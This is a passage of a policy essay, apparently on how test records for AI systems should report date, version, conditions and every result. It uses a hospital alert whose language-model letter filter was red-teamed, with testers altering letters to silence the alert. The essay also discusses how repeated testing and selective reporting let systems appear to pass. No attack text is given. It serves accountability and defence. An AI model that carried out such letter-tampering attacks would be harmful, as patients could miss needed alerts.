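|---|---|
| Which version did the testers attack, and which is running now? | 3.2 then, 3.3 now |
| What else has changed since, including settings, suppliers, equipment and patients? | A new analyser on 10 June |
| When did the test patients come to the hospital? | Between November 2025 and January 2026, before the new analyser |
| What could the attackers do, and for how long? | Alter letters for 40 hours, knowing how the filter worked |
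| What was the pass mark, and what were all the results? | At most 5%; the best attack succeeded on 2%, after one abandoned run |
| Should any of the changes have led to a new test? | Both should have, and neither did |
| Who is responsible for the next test, and when is it due? | The head of clinical safety; overdue since June |

Checking the alert's version is enough to show that the March result no longer describes it. The hospital has also twice broken its own rule about which changes require a new test, which is a more uncomfortable finding.

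A good answer to the chief executive would be:

> "Nobody has tested our alert against attack in its current form. The last attack test ended on 3 March 2026 and covered version 3.2. Two testers who knew how our filter worked had 40 hours, and their best attack silenced the alert for 8 of 400 patients (2%), within our limit of 5%. The laboratory changed its analyser on 10 June, and we moved to version 3.3 on 1 September. We should have tested again after each change but did not. The head of clinical safety will have version 3.3 tested by 15 January. We have stopped sending letters to the language model until then."

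This takes less than a minute to read aloud and begins with the gap instead of the pass. The old record will still be useful in January because the testers can start by replaying the 8 letters that worked and seeing whether the company's promised fix is real.

### How a record can mislead

A record can mislead readers even if every statement in it is true. The simplest way is to give the date of the report instead of the date of the test. The hospital signed its record on 20 April, so somebody could say in December that the report is 230 days old, even though 278 days have passed since the test.

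Software can make the same mistake without anyone intending it. Batzner and colleagues' format requires the date the record was created, but the date of the test is optional. One of their programs imports results from HELM, a widely used set of tests for language models, and looks for the time of the first request to the model. If it finds none, it enters the time of the import as the time of the test, so a two-year-old result could be dated today. It makes sense for the test date to be optional, because many older results don't have one and would otherwise be excluded. But when the program can't find a time, leaving the field empty would be safer than entering a wrong date.

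A recent test can also use old data. If the testers had run version 3.3 in November 2026 on data from the previous winter's patients, they would have learned about the new software but not the new analyser. Some of New York's repeat audits appear to have reused the previous year's data. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that each audit include the period its data came from, the tool's version number and the date of its first use.

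The hospital might instead show the chief executive the company's own test. That test may be good, but the company may have run it with a lower threshold, at a hospital with a faster laboratory. The IAPP writer warns that a supplier's documents don't replace the evidence that an organisation using a high-risk system needs under the EU's AI Act. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found that different employers had posted audits with many identical figures, apparently from the same underlying analysis. This may have been legal, but a job applicant reading one employer's audit could easily think it described that employer's own hiring.

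Repeating a test until the system passes is harder to detect. An alert with a true sensitivity of 77% would reach the 80% pass mark in nearly one test in five. If the company tests it on five different groups of patients, the alert has a better than 60% chance of passing at least once. The company could then publish that pass with an accurate date, version and result. Batzner and colleagues give every run its own identifier so that repeated and conflicting runs stay visible, but this works only for runs that people submit. The hospital issues the number before the test begins, which is a better protection. A customer who is shown only test 5 can then ask for tests 1 to 4.

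Overwriting old reports, as some New York employers did, can hide a decline in performance. A hospital that kept only its newest report could not show that sensitivity with missing data had fallen from 86% to 84% to 81% over three versions, each of which passed.

If the record gives only the product's name, readers may also not realize how little of the product the testers examined. "Alert 3.2 withstood small changes to vital signs" might describe a test of the risk model alone, without the letters, laboratory feed or nurses. The record should list the parts the testers ran and the parts they left out.

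### Objections to disclosure

Critics of such records could argue that people who have to give a test date will make renewing it their aim. New York offers some support. One auditor there marked hiring tools "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything. A hospital under pressure could likewise run ten harmless letters through its alert every January and report a fresh pass.

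This is a good argument against asking for a date alone. If the hospital must also give the conditions, the pass mark and every result, a reader can see that the test consisted of ten harmless letters. Someone would have to sign a false record to hide that. A full record won't stop a company from choosing easy conditions, so somebody competent still has to read it. But without a record, box-ticking would be just as common and much harder to notice.

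The risk of helping attackers is more serious. A published record could include the wording of a letter that works, and even a statement that nobody has attacked version 3.3 might attract someone looking for an easy target. The best way to reduce this risk is to give different readers different amounts of detail. The public could see the date, version, type of attack, time allowed, success rate and pass mark, while only the company, the testers and the regulator would receive the letters. When the UK's AI Security Institute published how long its experts had needed to break two systems, customers could learn a good deal from the figures, which were of very little use to an attacker.

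This reply doesn't fully cover a serious weakness that nobody has fixed. In that case, the hospital can reasonably delay publication as long as it tells the regulator at once, sets a publication date, and limits use of the alert in the meantime. Without a fixed date, hospitals would routinely cite security to avoid awkward questions.

Keeping a record adds fairly little work to a test, even for small organisations that may feel they lack the resources for any of this. If a test took 40 person-days and writing it up takes half a day, the record adds little more than 1%. Small banks in Deloitte's survey had 58 models on average, so at half a day each, one record per model would take 29 person-days a year. That is a lot for a small team, but the bank could start with the few models whose errors would do the most harm. The Federal Reserve's guidance also allows less rigorous work at banks with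 simpler operations.

The tests are the main expense, and recording them doesn't make them cheaper. Several small hospitals could share the cost of attacking the same version of the alert, then each test only what differs locally, such as its laboratory feed and its night staff. An organisation that can't afford even that can still write "never tested" in the record, which is free and warns the people who rely on the system. However, the Federation of American Scientists points out that the US agencies most likely to struggle with AI safeguards include some whose tools have the greatest effect on poor and marginalised communities. People who depend on such an agency usually can't go elsewhere after reading "never tested", so someone other than the agency would have to pay for the test.
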